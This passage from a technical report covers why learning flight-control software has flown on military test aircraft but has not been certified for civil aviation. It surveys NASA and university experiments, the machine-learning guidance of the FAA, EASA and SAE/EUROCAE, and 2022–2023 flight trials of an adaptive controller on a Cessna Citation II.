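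At China Lake, Aberdeen and Dugway, engineers could drop bombs and break aircraft wings where a failure would hurt nobody. A civil manufacturer can also test over an empty range, but its aircraft must later fly over cities, so this protection applies only during testing.

The limit on the learning term's authority is the only reason that applies fully to airliners, because it depends on the design and not on who owns the risk. Engineers could add a learning term limited to 2 degrees of elevator to an airliner's fixed controller and show that the aircraft stays safe with the term stuck at either limit. The term would correct small errors in the aerodynamic model. Airliner makers have much less need for this than a bomb maker does, because they measure the aircraft thoroughly anyway, and $10 million is a tiny part of the cost of developing an airliner. Researchers wanted a larger benefit, control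 after severe damage, but that needs more authority than such a limit allows.

### Trained networks on the X-62A and later aircraft

The learned controllers flown more recently on military aircraft are networks trained before flight. The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified to imitate other aircraft. Neural networks first flew it in December 2022, and in September 2023 they flew practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, with safety pilots aboard who could take over. Engineers had trained the networks in simulation by reinforcement learning, which strengthens the choices that lead to a reward. Between flights they changed the software, more than 100,000 lines over 21 flights by DARPA's count, but the weights stayed fixed in the air. In 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing also flew a Gripen E fighter with a network trained in simulation. The US Air Force's prototype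 drone wingmen, the YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A, made their first flights the same year. Their mission software is separate from flight control, so a newly trained tactic need not change the control laws that keep the aircraft stable. As far as the developers had described the Gripen and the drones by 2026, none of them changes its weights in flight either.

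## Why civil aircraft went without it, and what regulators accept now

In January 2018 Nguyen told an aerospace conference that adaptive flight control software had still not been certified for commercial airspace. Jacklin had reported the same ten years earlier. People in the field give four explanations: the authorities had no accepted way to judge such software, manufacturers did not seek approval, the benefit was too small, and a learning controller might crash a healthy aircraft. These explanations overlap, but the evidence partly distinguishes them.

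### No method and no precedent

Jacklin wrote that adaptive control had not reached the market because its certification process was undecided. In 2018 Nguyen listed five gaps from Jacklin's 2008 paper that were still open: design requirements, proofs of stability, benchmark simulations, monitoring tools and a certification plan. NASA had drafted some measures for adaptive controllers in 2009, such as a stability margin and the size of the error during learning, but Nguyen said they still needed checking in simulation and flight. There was also no standard simulation, so officials could not tell which manufacturers' simulations were good enough.

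The lack of a certification method only partly explains why civil aircraft went without adaptive controllers. Belcastro found no comprehensive process for certifying them in either commercial or military aircraft (*Validation and Verification of Future Integrated Safety-Critical Systems Operating under Off-Nominal Conditions*). Boeing's learning controller still went into guided bombs, because a military service can accept a risk that it cannot fully measure.

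DO-178 does not require structural coverage for Level D software, whose failure would have minor effects, so much of the difficulty with learning software disappears at this level. A manufacturer could have used a learning function at Level D to trim an aircraft for lower fuel consumption, with a fixed setting to fall back on. Wilkinson and colleagues saw little danger in such a function, yet they found no adaptive system of any kind in civil aviation. If the missing method were the only obstacle, a few such systems should have appeared at the lower levels.

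For much of the period, airliners also had no suitable place for a learning controller. The first airliner with digital fly-by-wire, the Airbus A320, entered service in 1988, more than 26 years after the MH-96 first flew on the X-15. Before then, most airline pilots moved the control surfaces through cables and hydraulics, and a computer could add only small corrections.

### Whether anyone applied

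Nguyen's account of the gaps mentions no application that the FAA refused, but the public record does not show whether anyone formally applied. Authorities keep certification projects confidential, and developers discuss their plans with the authority before writing most of the software. A manufacturer could have raised the idea, heard that it would be difficult and dropped it without leaving any public trace.

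The airworthiness rules gave manufacturers little reason to build adaptive controllers. The rule on aircraft systems, as Belcastro quotes it, requires equipment to work "under any foreseeable operating condition" and requires any failure that would prevent a safe landing to be extremely improbable. Manufacturers meet it with spare hydraulic systems, actuators and computers. The rule gives no credit for a controller that might save the aircraft after unforeseen damage, but the manufacturer would still have to show that the controller almost never fails dangerously.

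Makers of adaptive systems seem to have reasoned this way. Rockwell Collins, whose controller landed a model aircraft with much of one wing missing, said it could easily leave out the adaptive part. Low demand and the lack of a certification method also reinforce each other. Each company would gain from a precedent, but the first to apply would pay for it.

### Experiments on civil designs

Researchers did try adaptive control on civil aircraft. In 2001 John Kaneshige and Karen Gundy-Burlet of NASA's Ames Research Center described a neural flight and propulsion control system for a commercial transport. Like the second-generation F-15 system, it combined an inverted model with a learning network. When the normal surfaces could not produce enough force, the system moved other surfaces in unusual combinations and used the engines. More thrust on one side turns the aircraft, and because the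 engines of most airliners hang below the wing, more thrust on both sides raises the nose.

NASA test pilots and airline crews flew the system in a transport simulator with various failures. Kaneshige and Gundy-Burlet reported that it could improve handling and significantly increase the number of simulated aircraft that survived. Of the civil results, this is the most relevant to accidents such as the one at Sioux City, where the crew could steer only with the engines. But it came entirely from a simulator, so it depends on how well the engineers modelled the failures. Engines also respond much more slowly than control surfaces, which limits their use as a substitute.

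The FAA sponsored the other experiment, which James Steck and colleagues at Wichita State University published in 2003. It concerned light aircraft, whose pilots often have little experience. In their design, the stick commanded the flight path and a lever commanded the airspeed, so the pilot no longer had to coordinate pitch and power. An inverted model calculated the control movements, and a neural network corrected its errors. In simulation, the network kept the aircraft's response close to what the pilot commanded despite modelling errors and partial failures.

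Light aircraft were in some ways better candidates than airliners. Their makers can afford less wind-tunnel testing, and simpler controls would help their pilots on every flight, not only after damage. But light aircraft seldom have fly-by-wire controls, and adding actuators, sensors and backup computers would cost more than most buyers would pay. Neither study led to a certified product.

### Rare accidents and a rare danger

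Airliners sometimes crash because their pilots lose control. Belcastro cites an analysis of 126 loss-of-control accidents between 1979 and 2009, which killed 6,087 people. Belcastro also notes that autopilots usually disengage in abnormal conditions, leaving the pilot to fly the aircraft when it is hardest to control.

An adaptive controller could have prevented only some of these accidents. Belcastro's list of causes includes ice, wind shear, poor loading, software errors, spatial disorientation and mistaken recovery attempts by the crew, usually in combination. A network that restores the response of a weakened elevator does not help a pilot who misreads the attitude display. Belcastro concludes that no single measure would prevent loss of control and places adaptive control within a larger system that would also monitor the aircraft's health and manage the information the crew receives.

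As a rough estimate, suppose that a learning controller could have saved one in ten of the 126 aircraft, or about 0.4 a year, and that the fleet flew 30 million hours a year. The controller would then save one aircraft every 75 million flight hours, and it would do more harm than good if its own faults destroyed healthy aircraft more often than that. A controller that met the civil target of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours would save about 13 aircraft for each one it destroyed.

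There is a good case for adaptive control under the one-in-a-billion target, provided someone can show that a controller meets it. Even showing with 95 per cent confidence that the controller does no net harm would take about 225 million failure-free hours. The research flights covered a tiny fraction of that, and during them learning set off oscillations on the F-15 and the F/A-18. Nguyen's summary was that "incorrect learning is worse than no learning at all".

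The danger matters so much because the software learns on every flight, while the emergencies it is meant for almost never happen. Gain scheduling already gave good handling on all the other flights. The small benefit and unmeasured danger explain manufacturers' lack of interest better than the lack of a certification method alone. Without such a method, it was also difficult to prove that the danger was small.

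### What the FAA approved instead

In 2020 the FAA approved Garmin's Autoland on the Piper M600, a single-engine turboprop. A passenger can engage the system with a button if the pilot becomes incapacitated, or it engages by itself when the pilot stops responding. It chooses an airport based on weather, fuel, terrain and runway length, then flies there, talks to air traffic control by synthetic voice, lands and stops the engine.

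Autoland takes over far more of the pilot's job than the F/A-18's basic adaptive law, which adjusted one number in each axis. But it does not learn, and its designers could write down before delivery what it should do in each situation and test whether it did so. It also handles a more common and better-defined emergency, an incapacitated pilot in an undamaged aircraft. It would be of little use on an aircraft that had lost part of its tail, because it relies on control laws designed for an intact one.

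### The rules for machine learning in late 2026

Since about 2020, authorities have been writing rules for machine learning in aircraft, though flight control has not been their main concern. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, designers want to start with complex algorithms and image processing. In Europe, EASA has published a series of guidance documents called concept papers and has proposed formal rules. SAE International, an engineering standards body, is writing an industry standard with EUROCAE, and *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) describes the seventh draft. The table gives the position of each document.

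| Document | Status | What it covers | Learning in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA roadmap, Version I | Released August 2024; a plan with no legal force | AI in aircraft, starting with low-risk uses | A research topic that may need new regulations |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft of 3 June 2026; comments closed 12 August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation to earlier guidance | Not mentioned in EASA's announcement |
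| EASA rulemaking proposal, NPA 2025-07 | Published 10 November 2025 for comment | Supervised and unsupervised learning that assists or cooperates with people | Reinforcement learning postponed |
| SAE International and EUROCAE standard, ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft; target date 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, up to software Level C | Excluded from the first issue |

The FAA divides AI into "learned" systems, which engineers train beforehand and which stay fixed in service, and "learning" systems, which keep changing. The frozen network on the F-15 was a learned system, and the networks that corrected the aircraft's simulated failures were learning systems. The FAA can assess a learned system before it enters service and then assess each later version. It says that this is impossible for a learning system, so the assurance has to cover the learning itself. The F-15's learning networks updated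 their weights 80 times a second, which would make 288,000 versions in an hour's flight.

The roadmap suggests that new regulations might take the form of active performance monitoring or recurrent certification. Recurrent certification would mean checking the new weights between flights, which could work for slow wear but not for sudden damage. Active monitoring is quick enough for sudden damage, but it only helps if the damaged aircraft still has a safe controller to switch to. In 2020, the Aerospace Vehicle Systems Institute (AVSI), an industry research cooperative, still listed the conditions under which a monitor and fallback cannot protect a machine-learning system among its open certification questions (AVSI, 2020).

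The FAA also expects the designer to take responsibility for how the system behaves. If a controller learns, its manufacturer would be responsible for behavior produced by weights it had never seen, which is another reason not to apply for certification.

Even learned systems do not fit the current software guidance. The FAA says that designers cannot trace a neural network's weights back to the requirements, the same difficulty that Wilkinson and colleagues had found. It still expects the airworthiness regulations to be adequate for learned systems, because they state what equipment must achieve and leave the method open. As an example of machine learning already in use, the FAA cites ACAS X, the newest aircraft collision avoidance standard, which replaced hand-designed scenarios with risk models developed through machine learning.

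EASA sorts applications into three levels by how much human involvement they require. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act automatically under human oversight, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. An adaptive controller moves the control surfaces without the pilot's approval, so it would probably belong in Level 2 or 3. Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, covers Levels 1 and 2 (EASA, 2026). The proposed third issue adds Level 3.

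The third issue also adds reinforcement learning, the method used to train the X-62A's networks. This is a limited step towards adaptive control, because engineers normally train such networks in simulation and freeze them before flight. When EASA (2026) announced the draft, it did not say whether the guidance would apply to systems that keep learning in service.

The concept papers are guidance, but EASA has already applied the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are extra requirements written for one product. The binding rules will come from its November 2025 proposal, which sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI and also responds to the European Union's AI Act. According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply these specifications to particular fields of aviation,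 and intends to add reinforcement learning later.

The SAE and EUROCAE draft sets the clearest limits. It allows only supervised learning, in which engineers train a model on examples with known answers, and it rules out learning in service to limit the risk. It describes a deployed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A network that learns online could not stay qualified after its first update.

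The standard also cannot be used for anything above Level C, a limit the committee chose because the methods are new. An airliner's fly-by-wire control laws are Level A, so the first issue would exclude even a frozen network from running them. Zakrzewski, who showed how to bound the errors of a frozen fuel-gauge network, is the secretary of the EUROCAE group.

The work has gone slowly. The joint committee has existed since 2019, and its first ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but its EUROCAE page, *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. The page also gives a June 2027 target for an analysis of what reinforcement learning would require, in preparation for a second issue.

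### Whether any learning controller has won approval since 2018

As late as 2024, Konatala, Müller and colleagues wrote in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* that the FAA had certified no adaptive flight control system. The support they cite dates from 2005, so the statement by itself is weak evidence about recent years. The regulators' own documents are stronger evidence. The FAA called learning systems a research topic in 2024, and the industry standard that would help a manufacturer certify one excludes them. Regulators are therefore very unlikely to have approved a flight-critical controller that learns in flight by December 2026, and there is no public sign that they have.

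Applicants do not have to wait for the standards, because the FAA handles current AI projects through issue papers, which set out how a particular product can comply. The agency wants to gain experience with low-risk uses first. For small drones, it says Level D may be appropriate even for software that could cause a loss of control. A learning controller at that level would have to meet 26 DO-178 objectives, instead of the 71 at Level A. The most plausible first civil aircraft to use one is a small drone that flies over empty land.

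### A controller that learned to fly a business jet

The most relevant recent flights took place in the Netherlands, where Konatala and colleagues from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology tested a controller on a Cessna Citation II with an experimental fly-by-wire system. The Citation II is a small jet, but it is certified under the same European rules for large aeroplanes as airliners are. The crew flew 36 trials between November 2022 and December 2023.

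The controller begins with no model of the aircraft. A thousand times a second, it estimates how the latest small movements of the control surfaces have changed the aircraft's motion. It then chooses the next surface movement by weighing the expected tracking error against the amount of movement, much as the F-15 software did with its Riccati equation. It also uses reinforcement learning to estimate, from the errors it observes, how bad each situation is likely to become.

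A simplified version that looks only one step ahead shows the calculation. Let the aircraft's pitch rate be 1 degree per second too low, and let each degree of elevator add 0.1 in one step. The Citation's pitch controller had a penalty of 50 on squared error and 1 on squared movement. The best elevator movement *d* is the one that minimises

50(1 − 0.1*d*)² + *d*²

This gives 3.3 degrees, which removes a third of the error, and the next step removes a third of what remains. If the software had estimated the elevator's effect as −0.1, it would move the elevator 3.3 degrees the wrong way, and the error would grow by a third at every step.

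Errors of this kind happened in flight in two of the pitch trials in November 2022. The estimated effects had the wrong sign in both, and in one the controller's commands were also reversed. Lyapunov proofs commonly assume that the designers know this sign, but a controller that starts with no prior knowledge has to learn it.

The software also discounts old data quickly. Each update multiplies the influence of older data by 0.99593, so a measurement counts half as much after 0.17 seconds. This lets the controller follow a sudden change, but without a constant supply of fresh information, the software starts to fit its model to sensor noise, as Jacklin had warned. The Dutch trials avoided this at the start with deliberate control movements during the first 20 seconds, before the controller took over, but the crew of a damaged aircraft might not have that long.

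The results improved over time. Konatala and colleagues judged that the controller missed its specification in four of eight trials in November 2022, one of 13 in August 2023 and two of 15 in December 2023. The standard was fairly lenient, since two trials passed despite an oscillating response. Both December failures came from the same test, in which the crew extended the flaps to 15 and then 40 degrees and retracted them while the controller was learning. The controller coped with the flaps moving to 15 degrees and back in three other trials, and with the landing gear going down and up in one more.

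The group used flaps and landing gear as an indirect test of how the controller would handle a failure. These changes in configuration alter the aerodynamics considerably, but an ordinary gain schedule deals with them on every flight. The trials show that the software can quickly learn a flyable controller for a real jet, but they are weak evidence that it could handle damage.

Konatala and colleagues took much of their method from the NASA studies. Their list of certification gaps came from Jacklin, and they followed the same sequence of desktop simulation, tests with the final code, ground tests and flight. They skipped simulation with the flight hardware connected because the aircraft model was not available in the form that the hardware needed. Like the engineers who used RASCLE, they searched for the worst case automatically. A genetic algorithm varied the weight distribution, the control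 effectiveness and other quantities to find the combination that the controller handled worst, and they then retuned the controller for it. However, the search changed control effectiveness by at most 10 per cent, and a failure can easily remove half.

In simulation, the controller tracked commands less accurately at low speed because its cost calculation did not include speed or altitude. The engineers solved this by varying the penalty on tracking error with dynamic pressure. They set this penalty on the ground, so this part of the controller is a schedule of the kind that adaptive control was supposed to replace.

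Belcastro had argued that showing a system working in a few selected conditions is not enough, and that testing has to find where it stops being safe. The Citation flights began that search with the flaps at 40 degrees. Konatala and colleagues tested 11 of their 15 specifications and left four for later work: turbulence, the speed and overshoot of the response, engine failure, and handling qualities. Engine failure is the only one of the 15 that directly concerns a fault, and the F-15 and F/A-18 flights had shown that pilots can dislike the handling even when the tracking error is small.
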